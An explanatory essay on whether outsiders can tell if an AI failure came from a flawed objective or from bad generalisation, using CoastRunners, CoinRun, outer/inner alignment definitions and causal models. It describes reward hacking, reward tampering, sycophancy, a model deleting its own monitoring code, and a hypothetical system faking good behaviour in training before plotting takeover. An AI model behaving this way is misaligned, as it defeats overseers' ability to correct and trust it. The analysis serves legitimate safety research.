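# Can outside observers tell whether a model failure came from bad objectives or bad generalisation?

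## Two ways a trained model can fail, and what an outsider can see

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour rule by rule. They choose a measure of success, let the system practise or study examples, and gradually adjust it to score better. When a trained system later misbehaves, the measure may have rewarded something other than what the engineers wanted. Or the measure may have been fine, but the system learned a habit that scored well in training and works badly elsewhere. AI safety researchers have long treated these as separate faults with separate remedies. It is much less clear whether someone who only watches the system can tell which fault caused a particular failure, or whether there is always a definite answer.

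### From reward to behaviour

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as gradually tweaking these numbers to improve the value of an objective function, a formula for how well the model does at the task its designers set. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, the objective is a reward, given as points when certain things happen. The reward function is the rule for awarding these points. Training produces a policy, which maps what the system observes to its next action. An agent is a system that acts on a policy.

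Designers write the reward function, and the training process finds a policy that scores well on it. After training, the policy usually runs without any reward, so a fault in the reward function remains only through its effects on the policy.

A model's training distribution is the set of situations it meets in training and how often each occurs. Later situations are rarely exactly the same, and this difference is called distribution shift. A number puzzle shows why it causes problems. Someone who has seen 2, 4, 8 may have learned "double each time" or "add two, then four, then six". Both rules fit these numbers, but doubling gives 16 as the next term and adding gives 14.

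Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the same point in general form in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Training may be able to reach two different settings of a model's parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that both score well on the training data but lead to different behaviour on new data. Which one it reaches depends partly on luck, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) observed such a bias in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, but the agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of the runs they counted.

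### Specification and robustness

"AI Safety Gridworlds", a 2017 paper by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made an early distinction between the two faults. It presented a set of small test worlds, each with a reward function that the agent received and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designers actually wanted. A world posed a specification problem if the two functions differed, and a robustness problem if they agreed but the agent could still go wrong. Telling the two apart was trivial because the designers had written what they wanted as a formula, which hardly anyone does outside a gridworld.

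The division soon gained a third category, assurance. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced that the blog's first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, sorted technical safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. An overview of the field by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' intentions, robustness as whether it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as whether human operators can analyse and understand it. Working out afterwards which fault produced a failure falls under assurance.

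A specification failure occurs when the training objective or feedback rewarded something other than what the designers wanted. A robustness failure occurs when a model that received correct feedback behaves badly in situations unlike its training. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the proxy they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). A specification failure is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, and a robustness failure is a gap between the design and revealed specifications. An outsider can see the system's behaviour and usually guess what the designers wanted, but lacks the design specification, which would show where the gap is.

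This division persists in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than a hundred experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report names two ways for a model to become misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Goal misspecification occurs when the goal people give the model is an imperfect proxy for the one they have in mind. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model draws the wrong general lessons from its training data. The vocabulary has moved from robustness to goals, and the division now covers fewer failures, because the report discusses models that merely become unreliable in a separate section on reliability.

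### The boat and the coin

The standard example of a specification failure comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect success in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

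Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can change which policy gets the highest total reward. They are harmless if they are "potential-based", meaning that the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so a loop back to the start adds nothing. The rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners were not potential-based, and the agent could collect them again on every lap, so circling was not a mistake under that scoring rule. It also didn't require distribution shift, since the agent circled in the same game it had trained on.

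The usual example of a robustness failure comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles in between kill on contact. Only the coin carries a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always beside the right-hand wall and worth 10 points, then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, getting past obstacles as competently as before. In every training level, moving right had earned the same points as getting the coin, and the agent had learned to move right.

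The agent was never rewarded for reaching the wall, so the reward function does not appear to be at fault. (Whether the choice of training levels counts as part of the specification is a contested matter of definition.) Now suppose that a stranger sees only a recording of the agent running past the coin. The recording fits what actually happened, but it also fits a history in which a careless designer rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand wall and never for collecting coins. Because the coin was always beside the wall in training, the two reward functions would have given rewards at practically the same moments and would tend to produce the same agent. The recording would therefore look the same in both cases, although the careless designer's agent shows a specification failure and the real one shows a robustness failure.

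### Where the fault arose, and what the model was doing

Someone who asks why a model misbehaved may be asking one of two questions. The origin question is whether the failure came from the training objective or from how the model generalised. The motive question is whether, at the moment of failure, the model was pursuing an unwanted goal or erred through confusion or lack of skill. "Motive" and "goal" are shorthand here for patterns that explain behaviour, not claims about feelings.

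Shah and colleagues (2022) showed both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance, with an expert bot to follow. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a capability failure, in which a model stops acting competently towards any goal. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. Such a failure is called goal misgeneralisation because the model stays competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

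Classified by origin, both are robustness failures, because the feedback in training was correct. Classified by motive, they differ, because the agent that followed the bad guide competently did the wrong thing, as the boat in the lagoon did, while the agent with the flipped view made an ordinary blunder. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore a fault of generalisation by origin and a wrong goal by motive. Anyone who confuses the two classifications may see a model evidently pursuing a bad goal and wrongly conclude that somebody must have rewarded that goal.

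*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) first distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which the system does not know it is causing harm. The paper lists two sources of misalignment, goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose. Its example of a mistake is an AI system that took a joke for serious advice and suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The paper defines "knowing" very broadly, to include any factor that could in principle be predicted from the system and its training, even if the system could not put it into words. Researchers at Anthropic ask a similar question when a model complies with a harmful request, namely whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised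 it and complied anyway.

Some failures have more than one cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes cases in which people specify a goal imperfectly and the model then generalises badly. Shah and colleagues (2025) divide the causes of misaligned behaviour into incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition from other sources, such as inductive bias, but they allow that the categories may not separate clearly. They explain sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, under both. Under training inputs, raters gave better marks to answers that matched their views. Under flawed cognition, some part of the model infers the user's opinion, which then influences the answer. These explanations hardly conflict, since the raters' marks quite possibly produced that mechanism.

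### What an outsider has to go on

Evidence about a failure comes in four kinds:

1. Transcripts of the failure: what the model received and what it did, sometimes with its chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer.
2. The model's responses to altered inputs, such as a level with the coin moved or a request with one instruction reworded.
3. The training record (reward function, data, code, logs) and the ability to retrain the model under changed conditions.
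4. The weights, and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an output.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses "black-box" for access that only lets an auditor send queries and see outputs, "white-box" for access to weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" for access to training and deployment information such as data, code and internal test results.

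An outside observer has transcripts and can sometimes query the model. Even professional auditors are normally in this position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion, with access to internals and training data "highly limited". According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the guardrails around a deployed model can obscure the model's own capabilities, and caps on the number of queries may leave too few results for sound statistics. Someone who downloads a model with published weights can inspect every parameter but may know little or nothing about how the developer arrived at them.

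The scoring rule is the only item from the training record that an outsider needs to classify the boat's failure. With query access to the coin agent, an outsider could move the coin and find that the agent heads right regardless. That would show much about the agent's behaviour, but not which events had earned it points in training.

### Why the answer matters

A flawed reward calls for better feedback. For the boat, OpenAI suggested using human demonstrations, since the vast majority of people would try to finish the race, and having people rate the agent's runs. A very small number of ratings might have been enough to stop the circling. But feedback can also fail. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

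Better feedback on the same levels would not have helped the coin agent, because the feedback was already right. Poor generalisation calls for broader training data, such as levels where the coin and the wall are in different places. Shah and colleagues (2022) tested a similar fix in a small grid game where the agent gains a point for each apple, loses one for each collision with a monster, and can collect shields for protection. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always present, kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes, the length used in the test.

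A wrong goal can do more damage than a lack of skill. Making a model more capable is the natural way to fix its mistakes, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that this can backfire when the goal is wrong. If a planning system's understanding of the world improves while its estimate of reward stays biased, it will plan more competently towards the wrong end.

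The choice can also be between a cheap fix and an expensive one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating model behaviour, imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors the model's actions. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the software respond faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was subverting oversight on purpose, it will get round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection, such as the monitoring and access controls that Shah and colleagues (2025) propose for treating a model as an untrusted insider. The deleted code looks the same in both cases. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, starts from the point that confusion can also produce a concerning action, so the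 action alone cannot establish that a model is misaligned.

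## Where definitions draw the line between objective and generalisation

To say whether a bad objective or bad generalisation caused a failure, an investigator needs a rule for telling them apart. Three such rules have been in circulation since 2022. All three give the same answers for the boat and the coin agent, but this is only weak support for them, because nearly any sensible rule would do the same. In harder cases, applying a rule sometimes requires a fact that an outside observer doesn't have, or a decision that no fact could settle.

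### Low reward from a competent agent

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning. Put a trained policy in an environment that differs from training and record its trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions it goes through. The policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the training reward and its trajectories look more like the pursuit of a goal than like the output of a mechanism without one. An inequality makes the second condition exact:

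$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory. For the left side, imagine drawing a reward function $R$ from a list of candidates, each with a weight $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ fixed in advance, and then watching an agent that pursues $R$. The "agent mixture" is the overall probability of seeing $\tau$ in this way:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

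The right side, the "device mixture", is the same kind of sum over devices $d$, which are policies that nobody has optimised for anything:

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The inequality must hold on average over the policy's trajectories in the new environment. A popular choice for the agent term makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its reward, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R) \propto \exp(R(\tau))$. A policy that heads efficiently for some spot then fits the candidate "reach that spot" very well, which raises the sum even if nobody guessed the spot beforehand.

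Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small gridworld, where each candidate reward function gave reward on exactly one square. They reported negative log probabilities, so a lower score means a more probable trajectory. One policy kept walking to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. It counts as an agent because it scored 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. Another policy had memorised a single route and behaved randomly from any other starting point. It scored 72 and 69, which narrowly makes it a device. A third policy, which found the goal wherever it was, was correctly counted as an agent. The inequality only separates competence from breakdown, so the reward condition is needed to distinguish the policy that finds the goal from the one that competently goes to the wrong place.

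The reward condition also excludes specification gaming. Langosco and colleagues note that a model with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly on that reward, while a misgeneralising model scores poorly. The boat outscored human players, so its reward was misspecified. The coin agent misgeneralised, since it earned nothing when it ran past the coin.

The researchers concede that useful weights over goals are hard to define and that the sums become intractable in large environments. The weights matter because every policy is optimal for some reward function, so a list with enough odd goals could make any behaviour look purposeful. The definition also sets no threshold for "low" reward. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels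 with the ratio reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. It only occasionally got so distracted that it left chests unopened, so the detour usually just delayed its reward. Whether that counts as low reward depends on how heavily later rewards are discounted.

An outside observer could choose weights as well as anyone, but doesn't have the reward function, and without it nobody can work out whether the test reward was low. The reward function is easy to guess in a platform game with one coin, but not for a commercial chatbot.

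### Whether the model could have done what was wanted

Shah and colleagues (2022) wanted a definition of goal misgeneralisation that applies to any learning system, with or without a reward. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. Tuning could mean changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small amount of data. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to contain any representation of a goal.

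The agent that followed a bad guide around the coloured spheres is an example. In training, the expert bot dropped out at random partway through, so the agent also had to remember the order. Its behaviour in training was consistent with both the goal of visiting the spheres in the rewarded order and the goal of following the bot. With the bad guide, which Shah and colleagues call an "anti-expert", its behaviour was consistent only with following the bot, and it scored far below a policy that moved at random.

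The agent's skilful navigation is evidence for the capability condition, and Shah and colleagues add that the agent could in principle have noticed its mistake from the penalties. If no quick tuning could have got it to find the right order, the same run would count as a capability failure. Training also included an extra term for predicting the bot's position relative to the agent, and a strict reader might ask whether that term belongs to the objective. Shah and colleagues still treat the reward as correct, because none of it was for following the bot.

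An outsider who wants to apply this definition needs the scoring function, some assurance that the training feedback was correct, and a way to test capability. Anyone with query access can partly test capability by trying new prompts. If a reworded prompt brings out the intended behaviour, the model had the capability. Failing to find such a prompt is only weak evidence that the model lacked it, because fine-tuning might have succeeded, and outsiders often cannot fine-tune a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

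Outside observers can check the training data in one of the paper's own examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. Each was an arithmetic expression with two unknowns, whose values the model had to get from the user. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. The prompt served as the training set, so anyone who read it could confirm that the examples were right and that they called for the answer once all values were known. Outside observers can't check the source of habits that a model picks up in its developer's training runs in this way.

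### Scoring the behaviour with the original reward

Much of the debate uses the terms outer and inner alignment instead. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a reward function that captures what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a policy trained on that function tries to do what they want. Outer misalignment therefore corresponds roughly to specification failure, and inner misalignment to goal misgeneralisation.

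In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo (2022) proposes a way to classify a policy's behaviour in a new environment. Incompetent behaviour is a capability failure, and competent, desirable behaviour is aligned. Competent but undesirable behaviour is outer misalignment if the original reward function gives it a high score, and inner misalignment if the score is low.

Drawing the line this way requires a reward function to give sensible scores in an environment it wasn't written for. Ngo thinks that is reasonable when the new environment is fairly similar to the original or when the reward is very general, such as a human's evaluation. Under a large shift, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, so the distinction between bad objectives and bad generalisation becomes less clear. Ngo also considers large shifts the most worrying.

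"Competent" is also hard to define. A reader of Ngo's essay pointed out that it cannot mean "earning high reward", because then no behaviour could count as inner misalignment, and that it cannot mean "desirable" either. Another reader suggested that people call behaviour competent when it would earn high reward under some reasonable reward function they can imagine. Langosco and colleagues' weights express much the same idea numerically. An outside observer can make this judgement from behaviour alone, but scoring the behaviour again requires the reward function.

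Researchers classify reward tampering differently, but not because they disagree about what it is. In reward tampering, a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, so the recorded reward is high when an untampered version of the same function would give a low one. Ngo puts such failures in a separate category. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says reward tampering "can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization". Shah and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which models trained in environments that rewarded minor gaming, such as flattering the user, occasionally went on to alter their own reward code. They attribute this to a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation.

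### Two stories about pull requests

Shah and colleagues (2022) also described a hypothetical AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The system is trained on human programmers' judgements of its pull requests. It comes to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, which accepts a change, and eventually steals billions of dollars to bribe people into clicking it. They presented this as goal misgeneralisation.

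In the first of two later scenarios, programmers merge each pull request they judge useful, and the system gets a reward for each merge. Their judgments are correct throughout training. After deployment, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging changes that add useless print statements. The second scenario adds that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code to win the programmers' trust while it was already planning to take over.

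In an informal poll, more than ten full-time alignment researchers classified both scenarios. A majority called the first outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. These answers seem inconsistent, because the second scenario is the first with more information. If the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first must be either inner misalignment or undecided. The answers could be consistent if "outer" meant "probably outer", on the view that plotting during training is unlikely unless somebody mentions it, and at least one reader defended the first answer this way. The poll was small and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is weak evidence of their considered views. Perhaps people use "outer" when a story describes the training process and "inner" when it describes the model's thinking. That wouldn't distinguish most serious failures,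 because they involve both.

Under the objective-based definition, as with Rudner and Toner's three specifications, either the design objective departs from the designers' wishes or the behaviour departs from the design objective. Which of these happened in the scenarios depends on what the design objective was. If it was how well a change implements the requested feature, as a programmer judges it, useless print statements fail that test and the generalisation was at fault. If it was the chance that a programmer would click "merge", the captives' constant clicking satisfies it and the specification was at fault. The two candidate objectives agreed on every pull request in training, and hardly any company would have decided in advance what reward to give for merges under duress.

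The generalisation-based definition avoids this question because it depends only on the feedback the system actually received. The specification was at fault if that feedback was bad, and the generalisation was at fault if the feedback was good but the system still went wrong later. However, "good" is ambiguous. Good feedback might mean rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, and by that standard the programmers' feedback was flawless. It might also mean rewarding good outputs only when the system produced them for good reasons, and by that standard the feedback in the second scenario was flawed because the programmers kept rewarding a trick.

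| Definition | What it takes as the standard | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-based | How well the code implements the feature | Generalisation | Generalisation |
| Objective-based | The chance that a programmer merges it | Specification | Specification |
| Generalisation-based | Feedback rewards good outputs | Generalisation | Generalisation |
| Generalisation-based | Feedback rewards good outputs produced for good reasons | Open | Specification |

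In the table, "open" means that a fact is missing. The first scenario leaves out why the system wrote useful code, and finding out would settle that entry. The second scenario includes this fact, but its classification still changes from row to row. Even an investigator with a complete training log and a perfect record of the system's reasoning would have to choose which row's definition to apply.

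The origin question is still meaningful, because each row gives a definite answer for the second scenario, and two people who agree on a row can then argue about the facts. But someone who calls a failure a specification failure without giving the standard may have left out what determines the answer.

### Whether the training levels belong to the objective

Whether the coin agent's failure counts as a bad objective or bad generalisation also depends on a convention. The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but they also chose the training levels, which always put the coin beside the wall. If "the objective" means the reward function together with the training levels, an agent that only runs right gets the maximum score on that objective.

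Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argues for this reading. If a trained policy later behaves badly, either it was the best possible policy by the training objective, in which case the objective ranked a bad policy first, or the training process failed to find the best one. On this view, with perfect optimisation, every failure to generalise is an outer failure. Wentworth's example is contraception. Wanting birth control did not lead early humans to have fewer children, because it was unavailable, so evolution's "training objective" of reproducing in the ancestral environment never penalised that desire.

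In the discussion that followed, Ngo objected that training conditions never match the real world exactly, so nearly every problem after deployment would count as outer misalignment. The term "inner alignment" would then lose its purpose, because people had coined it for a particular kind of generalisation failure. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction, defended a definition based only on the reward function, assuming unlimited data from both training and deployment. Under that definition, a system that behaves well only until deployment is always an inner failure, whereas under Wentworth's it is an outer failure if the optimisation was perfect. Wentworth later added a note attributing the dispute to definitions, since the others had counted generalisation errors as inner failures from the start, but still found the names misleading.

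All these rules also rely on a boundary between training and what comes after, but some agents never stop learning. Shah and colleagues (2022) ran one in a world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the world, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. To call this goal misgeneralisation, they counted everything the agent had experienced until just before the trees ran out as its training data. If they had chosen a later cutoff, the period of low reward would have been part of training.

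### Cases that stay clean, and rewards that nobody gave

The strongest reply is that many cases are clear. When the reward is a piece of code, anyone who has the code can run it on the new behaviour, and people generally agree on what it ought to return, so there is little argument about the boat. But the code doesn't settle every case. One maze agent trained on yellow lines and later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation *if* the agent was meant to collect lines. If its designers had wanted yellow things, it generalised correctly. The training reward doesn't show which goal was intended, because it covered yellow lines and the test maze had none.

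A deeper objection is that, in the pull-request scenarios, the objective-based definition depends on a reward that cannot have shaped the system: the one that the company would have given for a merge in the human farm, but never did. Ngo makes this point when introducing a second way of sorting failures. No training takes place in the test environment, so the misbehaviour must come from the rewards that the policy did receive and how it generalised from them. Suppose that the company had added a rule that merges by captives earn nothing. Training included no captives, so the rule would have changed neither the rewards nor the resulting system. Rewriting the rule in response to a diagnosis of "bad specification", and changing nothing else, would therefore not have prevented the failure.

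The same objection applies to the case of the careless designer who rewarded the coin agent for touching the wall. The objective-based definition classifies that designer's agent and the real one differently, although both received practically the same rewards. A definition based only on the feedback given, as judged by outward behaviour, puts both under generalisation. This makes the outsider's position slightly less hopeless, because two histories that are indistinguishable in any recording get the same label.

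The reward rule for unseen situations did not cause the failure, but it does determine whether broader training will fix it. If both designers add levels with the coin in random places, the real designers' agent will be rewarded for reaching the coin, while the careless designer's agent will still be rewarded for ignoring it. The objective-based definition is therefore poor at explaining the failure but quite useful for choosing a remedy, which may be why people are reluctant to give it up.

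Of the two standards of good feedback, the one that considers only behaviour can be defended. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour or the state of the world, and holds that almost every reward function in the literature is of this kind. Byrnes defines outer misalignment as the reward function rewarding behaviour that is immediately contrary to what the programmer intended, or penalising behaviour the programmer wanted. This never happens during training in either pull-request scenario, so both are inner misalignment. That classification is sensible because a behaviorist reward cannot detect a model's reasons, and no other reward based on outward behaviour would have done better.

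The defence works only while rewards don't depend on what happens inside the model. Ngo notes that researchers have proposed rewards that depend on a network's activations. If those proposals succeed, more and more failures will be attributed to rewards that didn't penalise the wrong activations, and so will count as outer misalignment. Ngo welcomes this because turning inner failures into more legible outer ones is a step towards fixing them. But the same failure could then change class because somebody invented a better tool.

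Some researchers would rather use "outer" and "inner" to name two steps in a plan, first getting the reward right and then getting the model to pursue it, than to classify failures. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, rejects the plan itself, arguing that humans did not acquire their values by internalising a robust grading procedure. An investigator does not need to settle this dispute, because a failure needs explaining whether or not the plan was good.

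### Incorrect or merely incomplete

Shah and colleagues (2025) distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation by the specification alone. Specification gaming comes from an incorrect specification, which gives the system incentives its designers would not want. Goal misgeneralisation comes from an underspecified one, meaning that several goals fit it on the training data but differ on new data.

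This helps in one respect, because nobody has to imagine rewards in a human farm. The question is whether the training incentives were wrong or merely left too much open, and judged by outputs alone, the pull-request scenarios are underspecified. But every finite set of training data leaves something open, and the boat's training was both underspecified and wrong. Underspecification therefore can't separate the two kinds of failure. The classification depends entirely on what counts as "incorrect", which needs a standard just as "good feedback" did. If training rewarded every merge and every merge was deserved, the reward could be called incorrect because it was given for merges, or incomplete because it never separated merges from useful code. By the "imperfect proxy" test of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would presumably count as misspecified even though it never rewarded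 an undeserved merge in training.

Researchers also disagree about whether underspecification is a problem with the objective or with generalisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published two months before the DeepMind paper, describes goal misspecification as "often due to under-specification". Two prominent papers thus use the same word to explain opposite faults, and anyone comparing incident reports would benefit from checking which usage the writer had in mind.

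Shah and colleagues (2025) retell the pull-request story with different facts. In their version, the system earns reward for every pull request that goes live, including some with subtle problems that the reviewers missed, so some of the feedback is bad even by the simplest standard. They list this bad feedback as one possible reason for the outcome, alongside the goal the system had formed.

Real training data is probably less clear-cut than the tidy scenarios. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed tips when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues (2022) speculate that it had seen few harmful questions in training, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. That would be goal misgeneralisation. But the raters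 were told during training to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and they may have preferred this sort of answer. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such answers were quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others marking it down. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

A count of those ratings would help, and OpenAI might be able to produce one. But even if four raters in ten turned out to have preferred the harmful answer, none of the definitions specifies how much bad feedback makes a specification failure. If a single bad rating is enough, almost every large model has a specification failure, and any higher threshold looks arbitrary. It would be better to ask whether the failure would have happened without the bad ratings. Ngo's second proposal comes closer to this by sorting failures according to whether incorrect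 rewards or inductive biases "primarily" caused them.

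## What it means for a failure to have been caused by one or the other

The question of whether a chatbot would have misbehaved without the bad ratings is about the cause of one particular event. Philosophers and computer scientists call this actual causation and distinguish it from general tendencies. Flawed rewards may tend to produce bad behaviour even if they didn't cause a particular failure, just as smoking causes lung cancer although some smokers get it for other reasons.

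Courts commonly use a "but-for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. By this test, a flawed reward caused a failure if the model would have behaved well after training on a correct reward. The test often gives the right answer, but it is unreliable when something else would have produced the same result.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the problem with two rock-throwers. Suzy and Billy both throw at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. By the but-for test, neither throw caused the bottle to shatter, because it would have shattered without either one alone. The same problem arises in training if a flawed reward taught a model a bad habit that its inductive bias would have given it anyway. By the but-for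 test, neither the reward nor the bias caused the habit.

### Writing down what depends on what

Formal accounts of actual causation start from a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use a forest fire as an example. Let $L = 1$ if lightning strikes, $M = 1$ if an arsonist drops a lit match, and $F = 1$ if the forest burns. If either is enough to start a fire, the equation is $F = \max(L, M)$. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is $F = \min(L, M)$. Each equation works in only one direction, like an assignment in a computer program, so a fire that starts in some other way doesn't make lightning strike.

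The model does not explain some things, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind. A context assigns a value to each of these background factors, and in a model without feedback loops it determines the value of every other variable. To work out what would have happened without the match, one performs an intervention, replacing the equation for $M$ with $M = 0$ and leaving the others alone, and then solves the equations again. Using such a model to define causes is not circular, because the equations cover every combination of events, while the cause of a particular fire also depends on which events took place.

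A causal model of a training failure needs at least three variables. Take a hypothetical chatbot that flatters a user when it should have pointed out an error. Let $R = 1$ if the reward was flawed because raters gave high marks to flattery. Let $B = 1$ if the model's inductive bias favoured the proxy "agree with the user", which fitted most of the training examples because users were usually right. Let $O = 1$ if the chatbot flatters the user. Suppose an investigator has somehow established that both faults were present and the failure occurred, so that $R = B = O = 1$.

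### The three clauses

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. Their account is still the most influential, according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), although no definition is universally accepted and some authors prefer to keep several. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one.

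In the 2015 version, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$, in a model $M$ and context $u$, if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts hold: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
2. Changing the candidate removes the outcome, if need be with some other variables held at their actual values. In symbols, there is a different value $x'$, and a set of variables $W$ with actual values $w$, such that $(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
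3. Nothing in the candidate is superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

The arrows in the formula stand for interventions, and $\neg\varphi$ means that the outcome does not happen. The definition needs its third condition because the candidate $X$ can be several events at once. Without that condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

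When $W$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, and a single event that passes it is a cause under all three versions of the definition. Holding other variables fixed makes a difference in cases like Suzy's. The model of that case needs two more variables, one for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and one for whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same argument fails for Billy's throw because it would require supposing that Suzy's rock missed, when in fact it hit.

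The earlier versions of the definition let an investigator give other variables values they never had, with an extra condition to prevent abuse. The 2001 condition was too weak. Suppose A loads B's gun but B does not shoot, while C loads and fires another gun and kills a prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading B's gun was a cause of the death, because the investigator could suppose that B shot and C did not. The 2005 revision fixed this case. Under the 2015 version the problem does not arise, because variables can be held fixed only at their actual values, and C did shoot.

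### The same flattery under three models

In a *both-needed* model, the chatbot flatters the user only if the marks were flawed and the bias was present, so $O = \min(R, B)$. Correct marks would have prevented the failure, and so would a different bias. Each is therefore a but-for cause, and qualifies as a cause under every version of the definition.

In an *either-suffices* model, $O = \max(R, B)$, so correcting only the marks or removing only the bias would still have left the flattery. Under the 2015 definition, the pair is the cause and neither is a cause by itself, because holding actual facts fixed cannot make the outcome depend on either one alone. Under the 2005 definition, each is a cause, because an investigator may suppose the bias absent and then find that the outcome depends on the marks, and vice versa.

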